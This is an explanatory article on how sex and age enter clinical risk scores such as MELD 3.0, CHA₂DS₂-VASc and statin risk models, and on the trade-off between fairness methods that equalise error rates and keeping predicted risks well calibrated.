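Since 2002, US transplant centres have used MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) to decide who most urgently needs a liver. *Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* gives the original formula:

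MELD = 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 ln(INR) + 6.43.

Bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver clears, and INR measures how slowly blood clots. Creatinine causes the same problem here as in the GRACE score, because women have less muscle and produce less of it. According to Stanford Health Care, women scored 1 to 2 points lower on average than men with equally poor kidney function. Stanford also cites a study that found women were 14.4% less likely than men to receive a liver and 8.6% more likely to die while waiting for one.

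A 2016 revision added sodium. In July 2023, the US transplant network adopted MELD 3.0, which also includes albumin (a blood protein) and sex:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82(137 − sodium) − 0.24(137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85(3.5 − albumin) − 1.83(3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6.

Suppose a woman with a creatinine of 1.0 has the same kidney function as a man with 1.2, and both have normal sodium and an albumin of 2.5. The old formula scored her 1.7 points below him, and the new one reduces that gap to 0.4. Both formulas raise any creatinine value below 1 to 1. If her value were 0.7 and his 0.85, both would count as 1, so she would lose no points to him on creatinine, but the new formula would still give her the extra 1.33.

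Before the change, Goudsmit, Putter and van Hoek (2022) objected in *The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease 3.0* that MELD 3.0's developers had published a small improvement in ranking (a C-index of 0.869 instead of 0.862) but no calibration results, either overall or by sex. The developers replied that they had checked calibration in preliminary work. In the same exchange of letters, O'Leary and Bajaj called sex a "politically charged" variable and wanted a measure of muscle mass instead. The developers answered that muscle mass is hard to measure consistently across hospitals and that the usual definition of low muscle mass also depends on sex.

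Three evaluations compare results before and after the change. Plasencia's *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (2025) analyses the first year for the transplant network. UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025) summarises a study by several centres, including UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital system. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, followed patients for 180 days after they joined the waiting list.

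| Measure | Women, before and after | Men, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants per 100 person-years of waiting (Plasencia) | 78.7, 112.0 | 92.4, 108.9 |
| Deaths or removals as too sick, per 100 person-years (Plasencia) | 19.5, 20.6 | 16.9, 17.2 |
| Transplant within 90 days (UPMC) | 46.0%, 50.6% | 51.7%, 53.8% |
| Survival to 90 days (UPMC) | 91.5%, 92.1% | 93.6%, 93.2% |
| Survival to 180 days (Di Napoli and colleagues) | 92.9%, 92.3% | 93.9%, 92.8% |

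Women's access to transplants clearly improved relative to men's. The share of waitlisted women who died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 8.8% to 7.7%, while the share of men fell from 7.4% to 6.9%, so the gap narrowed from 1.4 to 0.8 percentage points. The number of women with these outcomes also fell, from 712 to 667, even though more women were on the list. The rate per person-year rose among women, but it is misleading here because it rose only as a result of women spending less time waiting.

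Di Napoli and colleagues call MELD 3.0 a failure because women still die more often on the waiting list. But in their data, the survival gap shrank from 0.95 to 0.51 points, partly because men's survival fell. They say both comparison periods covered 443 days of new listings, but the dates they give span about 320 and 415 days. Their results are better evidence that a gap remains than that the new score had no effect. In the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Kwong, Lake and colleagues also found a gap in 2024, with 15.0 deaths per 100 patient-years among women and 12.4 among men.

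Transplants rose for men too, probably because machines that keep donor livers viable let surgeons use more of them. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, separated this general rise from the effect of the new score by comparing the change among women with the change among men. Before MELD 3.0, women's odds of a transplant were 14% lower than men's. Three months after its introduction, women's odds had improved by 18% more than men's (interval 9% to 29%), which made the two roughly equal.

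That advantage then faded, and their statistical model estimated that by September 2024 women were worse off than before the change. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal transplant rates that Kwong and colleagues report for 2024 (108.8 per 100 patient-years for women and 111.8 for men). The study that UPMC describes found signs that the gap was still narrowing in the second half of the first year.

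Height may matter more than creatinine. When Tanaka and colleagues adjusted for height, the difference in transplant rates between women and men disappeared. A small patient often cannot take a large donor's liver, however high her score. The extra points for women help a tall woman as much as a short one, so they are a crude remedy. Di Napoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that one or two points for the shortest 8% of women would be enough to reduce deaths. The developers of MELD 3.0 considered height but found that sex had a larger and more consistent effect.

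MELD 3.0 still leaves out age, which Di Napoli and colleagues consider unethical. Among patients with scores above 34, they found a 180-day survival of 65% in those aged 65 and over and 87.5% in those aged 18 to 35. Two patients with the same score can therefore have very different risks of dying while they wait. Adding age would make the estimate of urgency more accurate, but as long as the sickest go first, it would also give more livers to older patients, who gain fewer years from them because they don't live as long after a transplant.

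Any score with a sex field also needs a rule for transgender patients. The network's form lets a transplant centre enter the sex recorded at birth or, for example, the sex that matches a patient's hormone treatment, which can change muscle mass. Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Reply*, found that the sex entered for the score differed from the sex recorded at birth for only 96 of 28,479 new candidates, and saw no sign that centres were using the field to gain points. By the end of follow-up, 49% of the transgender men and 69% of the transgender women had received a liver, but with 45 men and 51 women, chance could explain the difference.

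### A point removed from a stroke score

In 2024, the European Society of Cardiology moved in the opposite direction when it recommended dropping the point for being female from CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the stroke score for patients with atrial fibrillation. The resulting score, CHA₂DS₂-VA, still gives points for age, along with one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and vascular disease, and two for a previous stroke. The society argued that the point for women complicates practice and leaves out people who are transgender or non-binary. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* notes that the society rated the evidence at level C, the lowest.

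The statistical reason for dropping the point for female sex is that women's extra risk seems to have shrunk. Teppo, Lip and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification*, compared the two scores in 144,879 Finnish patients with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation who were not taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots. They sorted patients into low, moderate and high risk, with boundaries at 1% and 2% a year. They then added the net share of stroke patients whom the newer score, CHA2DS2-VA, moved to a higher group to the net share of other patients whom it moved to a lower one. The total was −0.118 in 2007–2008, so dropping the point made the classification worse. By 2017–2018 it was +0.070, slightly in favour of dropping it.

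Treatment may explain part of this change. Follow-up ended when a patient started an anticoagulant, which happened to 20% of patients in the first period and 68% in the last. The later results therefore describe a smaller, less typical group of untreated patients. If doctors had become quicker to treat high-risk women, the women who remained would appear to be at lower risk than women in general.

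A British study, *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme*, found no sex difference in risk at low scores, but women with a CHA₂DS₂-VA score of 2 or more consistently had more strokes than men. The sex-free score therefore understates these women's risk, but this makes little difference to their treatment because a score of 2 already qualifies a patient for an anticoagulant.

Women just below the threshold may lose out. *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke* examined 161 patients with atrial fibrillation who had had a stroke. Eleven of the 81 women scored 1 or less on CHA₂DS₂-VA, compared with one of the 80 men. This suggests lower sensitivity in women, but a study of stroke patients alone can't show how many women with the same score never have a stroke. Critics also point out that women's strokes tend to have worse consequences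 and that doctors have often undertreated women with atrial fibrillation. Worse consequences are a reason to lower the treatment threshold, but a poor reason to raise the risk score, because they don't make a stroke more likely.

The US guideline keeps the point for women but offsets it by setting their treatment threshold one point higher. It recommends an anticoagulant at a score of 2 for men and 3 for women, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Management of Atrial Fibrillation*. If s is the score without sex, a woman qualifies when s + 1 ≥ 3, which is the same as s ≥ 2. Doctors who follow the US and European rules will therefore recommend the drug to the same patients.

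The guidelines do not agree on a single score. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) describes quality measures from August 2026 that are still based on the 2023 US guideline. However, epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reports that the measures now accept other validated stroke scores. This flexibility could lead a doctor to mistakenly apply the European threshold to the American score, in which case women would qualify for treatment with one fewer risk factor than men.

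### One calculator under two guidelines

*Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* (*American Journal of Managed Care*, 2023) applied three calculators to patient records from two Stanford hospitals. The researchers then counted strokes and deaths among people whom the guidelines would have left untreated or sent home early.

CHA₂DS₂-VASc ranked stroke risk more accurately among women (C-index 0.69) than among men (0.65). Under a 2014 US guideline that set the treatment threshold at 2 for everyone, no woman below the threshold had a stroke. After the threshold for women rose to 3, 1.9% of the women below it had one. Women were still among the groups with the fewest strokes below the threshold, so the change removed their advantage without putting them at a disadvantage. The study counted only the harm of undertreatment, but a higher threshold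 also spares many women a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

The older MELD, which gives no points for sex, ranked women less accurately than men (0.77 against 0.82). Among patients who scored below 15, whom hospitals rarely list for a transplant, 2.1% of women and 1.2% of men died. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for this difference, but the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.8% to 3.6% for women and 0.5% to 2.1% for men), so chance could easily explain it.

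The study's clearest example concerns ethnicity. CHA₂DS₂-VASc ranked stroke risk more accurately among Hispanic patients than in any other group, yet Hispanic patients left untreated under the 2014 guideline had the highest stroke rate of any untreated group (3.3%). Their risk at a score of 1, just below the threshold, was unusually high. The disparity disappeared under the later guideline, although the score had not changed. *Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* therefore recommends that hospitals check calibration near the threshold and repeat the check whenever a guideline changes.

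### Should younger adults have a lower threshold?

A threshold based on ten-year risk rarely selects younger adults, even those with serious risk factors. If the woman in the PREVENT example had diabetes at 45, her risk would be about 3%, still below the 5% threshold, though she might live with damaged arteries for another 40 years. Guidelines often have separate rules for people with diabetes because a ten-year threshold can miss them.

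The European Society of Cardiology's 2021 prevention guideline set lower thresholds for younger people. The last column shows the number of people without an event that doctors using each threshold accept treating for every person who would have one within ten years.

| Age | Ten-year risk that counts as high | Needless treatments accepted per case |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 2.5% | 39 |
| 50 to 69 | 5% | 19 |
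| 70 and over | 7.5% | 12 |

Over ten years, the guideline thus allows three times as many needless treatments per case in the young as in the old. The argument for this is that younger people continue to benefit after the ten years end. The age bands also create abrupt changes. A 49-year-old with a 3% risk is classed as high risk, but at 50 the same person is not, despite being slightly more likely to have a heart attack.

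A 2025 update of the European society's cholesterol guideline went back to the same thresholds at every age, 10% for high risk and 20% for very high risk. The 2026 US cholesterol guideline uses the same ten-year risk thresholds for women and men.

Another solution is to estimate risk over a longer period, as PREVENT's 30-year equations do. Combining the ten-year risks at 45, 55 and 65 gives a rough 30-year risk from age 45 of 7.6% for the woman and 10.5% for the man, assuming that their cholesterol and blood pressure don't change and that neither dies of another cause. With a 30-year threshold of 10%, he would qualify for treatment at about 45 and she at about 49. With the 5% ten-year threshold, he qualifies at about 62 and she at about 67. The longer period brings treatment forward by almost two decades for both, but she still qualifies four or five years after him. Both would also take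 pills for many more years, and few trials have followed patients for close to 30 years.

A clinic could have women and men both qualify for treatment at 62 by lowering the ten-year risk threshold for women to 3.6%. It would then accept 27 needless treatments per case in women and 19 in men. The risk scores don't justify this difference, since they already take sex into account. Separate troponin limits are easier to defend because they correct for different normal levels in women and men. A lower risk threshold for women would need evidence that they gain more from treatment at the same risk, or suffer less harm from it.

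The case for a lower treatment threshold in younger people is stronger because they have more years in which to benefit. But a long-term estimate accounts for those years directly, whereas a threshold set by age band only approximates them and changes abruptly on a birthday.

### What the law allows

US law does not ban sex or age as inputs to a clinical model. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in healthcare that receives federal money, and a 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools", which include simple scores as well as AI. Since May 2025, the rule has required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's extension of sex discrimination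 to gender identity, but that dispute was not about sex and age as inputs.

The duty to look for tools that may discriminate depends on which inputs a model uses, so a hospital could review PREVENT, which includes sex, and overlook a sex-blind score that is wrong for both sexes. The general ban on discrimination still covers the second score, but someone has to notice the problem first. Race is more legally sensitive than sex or age because, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues explain, US courts examine its explicit use especially strictly.

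Under the European Union's 2004 directive on equal access to goods and services, differences in healthcare due to physical differences between women and men are not discrimination. That leaves room for separate equations or limits for each sex where the evidence supports them. The EU's directive on age discrimination covers employment, so the rules for age in healthcare depend largely on national law. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, but for AI in medical devices this requirement starts no earlier than August 2027.

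## What happens when error rates are forced to be equal?

Forcing a model's error rates to be equal usually narrows the gaps between groups, but it often makes its predicted risks less accurate. In one test, a heart-risk model with more equal errors predicted a 20% risk for people whose real risk was about 44%. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, a review, reports that the definitions of fairness developers of clinical models use most often are equal opportunity and equalised odds, both of which are based on equal error rates. Developers can pursue them by changing the thresholds after training, penalising unequal errors during training, or training the model against a second network that predicts each patient's group.

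### Separate thresholds and a lottery

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds, along with a way to meet either criterion without retraining the model. The method uses only a patient's score and group. For equal opportunity, the developer sets a threshold for each group so that the true positive rates match. Equalised odds is harder because moving a threshold changes both the true and false positive rates, so thresholds that match one rate usually leave the other unequal. The method therefore randomises some decisions, so that only some of the patients with a given score are flagged.

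In the invented cohort from the second section, equalising both error rates would leave some high-risk patients untreated while treating some low-risk ones. The cohort has 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients, each with an accurate risk score of 5% or 20%, and the clinic normally treats anyone at 10% or higher. To equalise the error rates, it would treat only 335 of the 600 older patients who score 20%, chosen by lottery. It would treat all 100 younger patients who score 20%, plus 223 of the 900 who score 5%, also chosen by lottery.

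| | One threshold | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Older, sick and flagged | 120 of 140 | 67 of 140 |
| Younger, sick and flagged | 20 of 65 | 31 of 65 |
| Older, healthy and flagged | 480 of 860 | 268 of 860 |
| Younger, healthy and flagged | 80 of 935 | 292 of 935 |
| All sick patients flagged | 140 | 98 |
| All healthy patients flagged | 560 | 560 |

The true positive rate is now 48% and the false positive rate 31% in both groups. The clinic treats as many healthy people as before but identifies 42 fewer people who will fall ill. If nine unnecessary treatments offset the benefit of one detected case, as the 10% threshold implies, the net benefit falls by more than half. No other rule based on these scores and age could equalise both error rates with a smaller loss.

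The scores stay accurate, as they did with separate thresholds for emergency admissions. But a doctor would have to explain why a younger patient with a 5% risk gets the treatment and an older patient with a 20% risk does not.

Hardt and colleagues defend the loss of accuracy as an incentive to improve predictions. A lender that must equalise its error rates bears the cost of its poor predictions, which gives it a reason to collect better data. The loss shrinks as predictions improve, and a perfect model satisfies equalised odds automatically. This argument is weaker in medicine, where the harm from a missed heart attack falls mainly on the patient.

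In the KAISEN audit of invented patients, Roy and colleagues found that using a separate threshold for each group reduced the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates in all 48 test runs, by 0.285 on average. Recalibrating the scores for each group made the predicted risks more accurate but narrowed that gap in only 19 runs.

### Equality as part of the training

An ordinary training algorithm looks for the model with the smallest average loss, a number that grows when the model gives a low risk to someone who falls ill or a high risk to someone who stays healthy. A developer who also wants equal errors can add a penalty and minimise

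average of ℓ(y, f(x)) + λR.

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss for a patient with outcome y and score f(x), R measures how far the model violates the fairness criterion, and λ sets the weight given to R. When λ = 0, the model is trained on the ordinary loss alone.

One simple choice of the penalty R compares average scores. Among patients who have the outcome, the developer subtracts the overall average score from each group's average and squares the difference. The developer does the same among patients without the outcome, then adds up all the squares. In the invented cohort, R is 0.0064 even though every score is accurate, because older patients with the outcome average 17.9% and younger ones average 9.6%. R would be zero if the model gave all 2,000 patients the same score, so a strong penalty can push a model towards scores that barely differ between patients.

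Other versions compare the whole distribution of scores, or the error rates at a particular treatment threshold. To compare error rates during training, developers replace the flag's jump from "no" to "yes" at the threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, because the jump gives the training algorithm no slope to follow.

Adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues used on clinical notes, replaces the fixed formula for R with a second network, the discriminator. Here the discriminator tries to guess a patient's group from the score and the true outcome. If L₁ is the risk model's ordinary loss and L₂ is the discriminator's loss, the developer alternates between two steps:

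- adjust the risk model to minimise L₁ − λL₂
- adjust the discriminator to minimise L₂.

The risk model can lower its total loss either by predicting the outcome better or by making the group harder to guess. Once the score no longer helps the discriminator guess the group, women and men with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores, so equalised odds hold at every threshold. This works only if the discriminator is also given the true outcome. Otherwise, training would push the model towards demographic parity.

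### Equalising by sex and by age

Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, tried adversarial training on the records of 250,509 Stanford patients aged 40 and over. They trained an ordinary model and separate versions that equalised errors by gender, age or race. During an average follow-up of 2.9 years, 1.35% of the patients had a heart attack, a stroke or fatal heart disease. The share rose from 0.6% in the youngest age group to 4.0% in the oldest.

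| AUROC | Ordinary model | Equalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (equalised by gender) | 0.773 | 0.743 |
| Women | 0.768 | 0.749 |
| Men | 0.769 | 0.731 |
| Everyone (equalised by age) | 0.773 | 0.694 |
| 40–54 | 0.726 | 0.689 |
| 55–64 | 0.741 | 0.742 |
| 65–74 | 0.699 | 0.672 |
| 75 and over | 0.679 | 0.662 |

Equalising error rates by gender made the risk ranking worse for both women and men. Equalising them by age lowered the overall AUROC much more, but the AUROC within any age group fell by at most 0.037. Most of the overall drop probably came from comparisons between patients of different ages. The ordinary model can use age to rank an 80-year-old who falls ill above a healthy 45-year-old, and adversarial training removes much of that advantage.

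The training made false negative rates much more similar across age groups. At a threshold of 7.5%, their spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.35 to 0.04, while the spread of false positive rates fell only from 0.93 to 0.52. The threshold may have exaggerated the improvement in false negative rates. It comes from guidelines on ten-year risk, so it is high for patients followed for about three years. A model that misses almost everyone who falls ill will have nearly equal false negative rates at every age without benefiting any patient.

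Pfohl and colleagues contradict themselves on calibration in this study. They write that equalising error rates worsened calibration in the whole population, but also that they saw no such trade-off, because the Brier score improved. It fell from 0.0143 to 0.0136 when they equalised error rates across age groups. The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration, and it improved even though ranking got worse, so calibration probably improved.

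But the ordinary model seems to have been poorly calibrated before adversarial training. Giving every patient the base rate of 1.35% would score 0.0135 × 0.9865 = 0.0133, which is better than either model, and a perfectly calibrated model can never do worse than that. The test set had only about 340 events, so this benchmark is uncertain by about 10%. Adversarial training may have helped only by pulling exaggerated scores towards the base rate. We would need a calibration plot for each age group to tell whether it would leave a well-calibrated model intact.

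### Penalties in three databases

The 2020 study by Pfohl and colleagues was much broader, covering 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic. The data came from 198,644 Stanford hospital patients, about 8.1 million insured Americans and 26,170 intensive-care patients in Boston. The outcomes included death, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. For each combination, the researchers tried six penalties at ten strengths (λ from 0.001 to 10).

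As the penalty for violating equalized odds or equal opportunity increased, performance fell steadily in every group, with few exceptions. Calibration within groups generally got worse too.

In the Stanford readmission results, penalising unequal opportunity by sex widened the difference it was meant to remove, from 0.0056 to 0.0069 at the highest λ. The difference was only about half a percentage point of predicted risk at the start, so there was little to gain.

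Applying the same penalty by age brought the age groups' scores together. The distance between the groups' scores and everyone's fell from 0.041 to 0.001, but the AUROC dropped sharply at every age, as one would expect if the model had begun to give nearly everyone the same score.

Penalties occasionally helped a group. A penalty for violating demographic parity by race raised the AUROC for readmission among Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method may overstate how much accuracy is lost by enforcing equality. An algorithm that limits inequality to a fixed amount might lose less accuracy than one that penalizes every violation.

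### What a distorted score does to statin treatment

A lower AUROC is hard to translate into consequences for patients. An overlapping group of Stanford researchers therefore tested equalised odds against the US statin guideline of the time. Doctors were to consider a statin from a ten-year risk of 7.5% and a high dose from 20%. (The 2026 guideline has lowered these thresholds to 5% and 10%.)

The researchers used data on 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 from six long-running US studies. None had cardiovascular disease or took a statin at the start. The researchers compared Black women, Black men, other women and other men, and built three versions of a risk model:

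- an ordinary logistic regression with sex and race among its inputs
- the same model recalibrated separately for each of the four groups
- a model with a penalty on unequal true and false positive rates at 7.5% and 20%.

They checked each version with a measure they called threshold calibration error. An ordinary calibration measure averages over all patients, most of whom are nowhere near a treatment decision. Threshold calibration error looks only at the score where the decision changes. For group a and threshold t, it is

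t − gₐ(t),

where gₐ(t) is the observed risk of people in that group whose score is t. If people with a score of 7.5% have a real risk of 6%, the error is 0.015. A positive error means that the model overestimates risk at the threshold, and a negative one that it underestimates it.

| All four groups together | Ordinary | Recalibrated by group | Equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at 7.5% | 0.012 | −0.001 | 0.033 |
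| Real risk at a score of 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Error at 20% | 0.006 | 0.000 | −0.236 |
| Real risk at a score of 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |

As intended, the penalty made false positive rates more similar across the four groups, reducing their standard deviation at the 7.5% threshold from 0.094 to 0.054. But a doctor who used the equalised model and followed the guideline would start statins at a real risk of about 4%, accepting 23 needless treatments per case instead of 12. The same doctor would reserve the high dose for people whose real risk was 44%. That estimate is imprecise, but the lower end of its interval is still 33%.

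The AUROC was 0.827 for the ordinary model and 0.822 for the equalised one, so it would not have revealed the problem. The penalty barely changed how the model ranked people, but it distorted their scores, making low scores too high and high scores too low. Inflated scores produce more false alarms and fewer missed cases, and deflated scores do the opposite. The model therefore reached similar error rates partly by overestimating risk at one threshold and underestimating it at the other.

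Recalibration by group had the opposite effect at the 7.5% threshold. It made the predicted risks more accurate in every group but widened the spread of false negative rates from 0.020 to 0.038, a conflict that the impossibility theorem predicts.

At 20%, recalibration failed. The average over all four groups was right, but the spread of the calibration error between groups rose from 0.016 to 0.038, about the same as in the equalised model. Black men given a score of 20% by the ordinary model had a real risk of about 17%. Those given the same score after recalibration had a real risk of about 27%, though this figure could be anywhere from 19% to 40%. The recalibration used only 2,562 people across the four groups, and few of them had a high predicted risk. Recalibrating a group with so little data can replace a small error with a larger one.

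The equalised model's error of withholding a high-dose statin until the risk reaches 44% is much harder to defend than its error of starting a statin at 4%. The guideline committee chose its 7.5% threshold by judgment, after comparing how many people must take a statin to prevent one heart attack or stroke with how many must take it for it to cause one case of diabetes. If those two harms counted the same, the threshold for a moderate dose would be about 2.5%, so starting a statin at 4% could still do more good than harm.

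The researchers tried four penalty strengths and reported results for the only one that reduced the spread of false positive rates while keeping false negative rates similar at both thresholds, so the damage did not come from a needlessly strong penalty. However, their groups combine sex with race, so the experiment does not show how much distortion would result from equalising errors between women and men alone.

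### Can new thresholds repair the damage?

If an equalised model's scores are wrong in a known way, a clinic could compensate by giving the high dose at whatever score corresponds to a real risk of 20%. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on US insurance records of people aged 40 to 75. The researchers penalised unequal errors across groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex, with a penalty weight λ of up to 10, and calculated the net benefit of statin treatment in each group.

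The weakest penalties (λ = 0.01 and 0.056) caused little or no loss of net benefit and improved calibration. This was possible because, as in the 2019 study, the ordinary model was somewhat miscalibrated. Here, it overestimated everyone's risk. At the strongest penalties, the scores clustered around the base rate and net benefit fell clearly in every group. Most of the loss came from inaccurate risk estimates at the treatment threshold, and only a little from poorer ranking.

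Correcting the thresholds recovered most of the lost benefit, but the error rates then differed between groups about as much as they had under the ordinary model, or more. A clinic that made this correction would therefore lose the equality it had imposed, and its model would rank patients slightly less well than the ordinary one.

The researchers also tried methods that aim for equal AUROCs or the best performance in the worst-served group. After they corrected the thresholds for miscalibration, no method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training on everyone's data. They conclude that developers should build calibrated models that predict well for each group, then choose thresholds based on the benefits and harms of treatment.

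That conclusion depends on three assumptions. One is that a statin lowers everyone's ten-year risk by the same proportion, 27.5%, and has the same drawbacks for everyone. Among people with a 7.5% risk, the drug would then prevent an event in about 2 of every 100. Using 7.5% as the treatment threshold implies that the drug's drawbacks are as large as this benefit. If older people have more side effects, their best threshold is higher.

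The researchers also assume that the records miss heart attacks equally often in every group. If doctors underdiagnose women, even the net benefit figures are wrong, and equalising error rates on the same records would not correct them.

Finally, they assume that a clinic can treat everyone above the threshold. When places are limited, some people who would benefit must go without, and a shared threshold may leave one group with more unmet need than another. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) suggests that the clinic could then keep the threshold closer to the ideal for the group that benefits least. This is an argument for separate thresholds, but their purpose would be to increase that group's benefit, and error rates might remain unequal.

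### Smaller gaps in newer models

The studies of real patients so far come from overlapping teams at Stanford, and most concern heart risk. *Developing Fairness-Aware Task Decomposition to Improve Equity in Post-Spinal Fusion Complication Prediction* (Yuan, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Its model, FAIR-MTL, predicts how many types of complication a patient will have after spinal surgery (none, one, two, or three or more). It sorts patients into clusters by age and gender. All patients share the first layers of the network, but each cluster has its own final layers, and small clusters get more weight in training. The training does not directly require equal error rates.

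The model's equalised-odds gap by age was 0.148, compared with 0.444 for an ordinary neural network, and its gap by gender was 0.094, compared with 0.138. Yuan and colleagues call its performance competitive, but its overall AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.86 instead of 0.89. The intervals overlap, so chance could explain that difference. The accuracy by group is more concerning.

| Accuracy | Ordinary network | FAIR-MTL |
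|---|---|---|
| Women | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Men | 83.2% | 74.5% |
| 0–18 | 79.1% | 75.0% |
| 19–35 | 85.0% | 76.5% |
| 36–50 | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| 51 and over | 76.3% | 74.4% |

Accuracy became more similar across ages because it fell in all four age groups, and fell most in the group where it had been highest, an effect known as levelling down. By sex, accuracy rose 1.4 percentage points for women and fell 8.7 points for men.

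The test set was also small, at most about 420 patients. If they were spread evenly over four age groups and four levels of severity, each combination would contain about 26 people, and a true positive rate near 50% would have a margin of error of 19 percentage points. After testing versions of the model with parts removed, the researchers concluded that every part is needed for fairness, but the version without shared layers had a smaller age gap (0.094) than the full model.

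FAIR-MTL had more encouraging results in a second test, on South Korean surgical records. It predicted death after surgery with an age gap of 0.054, compared with 0.195 for the ordinary network, and its AUROC was higher in all four age groups. Its separate final layers let it weight risk factors differently by age, so this improvement could come from a better fit. Better fit can shrink a gap without a trade-off, unless the gap is due to different base rates. Accuracy rose from 71% to 88% in patients aged 75 and over but fell from 96% to 91% in those under 35.

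Yuan and colleagues report no measure of calibration for either dataset. The statin model's AUROC barely changed while its scores became badly wrong, so a good AUROC does not show that FAIR-MTL's probabilities are accurate. A surgeon would need to know whether they are accurate at a patient's age before telling that patient the chance of a serious complication.

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) did measure calibration. They compared ordinary training with two ways of hiding a patient's group from the model's internal representation of the data. Hiding it among all people leads to demographic parity, while hiding it only among people with the same outcome leads to equalised odds. The table shows their results for US census data on income, where they could test the methods on large gaps in base rates.

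| Training | AUROC | Equalised-odds gap | Calibration gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Group hidden among everyone | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Group hidden within each outcome | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Hiding the group among everyone, which many developers regard as the fair option, made both the errors and the calibration less equal. Hiding it among people with the same outcome came close to equalised odds and made ranking only slightly worse, but the difference between the groups in average calibration error rose from 2 to 15 percentage points. This method is also unreliable. In data on crime in US communities, it widened the equalised-odds gap from 0.20 to 0.28.

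Parikh and colleagues also identify an advantage of equalised odds, which requires that scores not depend on group among patients with the same outcome. If a disease becomes more common in women but presents in the same way, a model that satisfies equalised odds will continue to do so, because the distribution of scores stays the same among sick women and among healthy women. A model that had predicted risk accurately would start to underestimate women's risk and need recalibration.

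Their main medical objection is that equalised odds can hide differences in severity. If women with heart failure tend to reach hospital later than men, when the disease is more advanced, sick women should have higher scores on average than sick men. But equalised odds at every threshold requires sick women and sick men to have the same distribution of scores. A woman with severe disease would then get the same score as a man with a milder case, and a doctor using the scores to decide whom to see first could not tell that she was sicker.

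## Which corrections keep the risks accurate?

Recalibration keeps risks accurate because it adjusts a model's scores to match the outcomes observed in each group, regardless of the effect on error rates. It requires no retraining, only the scores, the recorded outcomes and each patient's group. But it cannot make the model better at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk patients within a group, such as women or 80-year-olds, which requires a better model and is much harder to achieve.

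### Recalibrating one group at a time

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 women and 1,000 men a score of either 5% or 20%.

| | Fell ill, of those who scored 5% | Fell ill, of those who scored 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 32 of 800 (4%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Men | 48 of 800 (6%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Everyone | 80 of 1,600 (5%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

The model overestimates women's risk and underestimates men's. Because it is perfectly calibrated across all patients combined, a single adjustment for everyone would change nothing.

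To recalibrate by sex, an analyst takes patients whom the developer did not use for training and converts each score s to its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)). The logit of 5% is −2.94 and the logit of 20% is −1.39. The analyst then fits a logistic regression separately for women and men, with the logit as the only input:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(s).

The intercept a moves all of a group's risks up or down. The slope b spreads them out if it is above 1 and pulls them together if it is below 1. For women, the logits of the real risks (4% and 10%) are 0.98 apart and the logits of the scores are 1.56 apart, so the slope is 0.98/1.56 = 0.63. The intercept is −1.32. For men, the slope is 1.22 and the intercept is 0.85.

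A score of 20% now becomes 10% for a woman and 30% for a man. The formula also adjusts scores in between, so 10% becomes 6% for a woman and 14% for a man. A real score has many levels, and the fitted line will not match the observed risk at every one, so the analyst should check the new calibration curves on other patients.

The order of patients within each sex doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.60 for women and 0.70 for men. The overall AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.70, but only because the new scores place men above women who had the same original score.

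Comparing only the total numbers of predicted and actual cases can miss scores that need correcting. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* tested existing scores for predicting raised blood sugar. In one cohort, the Framingham clinical model predicted 64% as many cases as occurred among men and 105% as many among women. The total for women was nearly right, but their calibration slope was 0.44, which means the high predictions were too high and the low ones too low.

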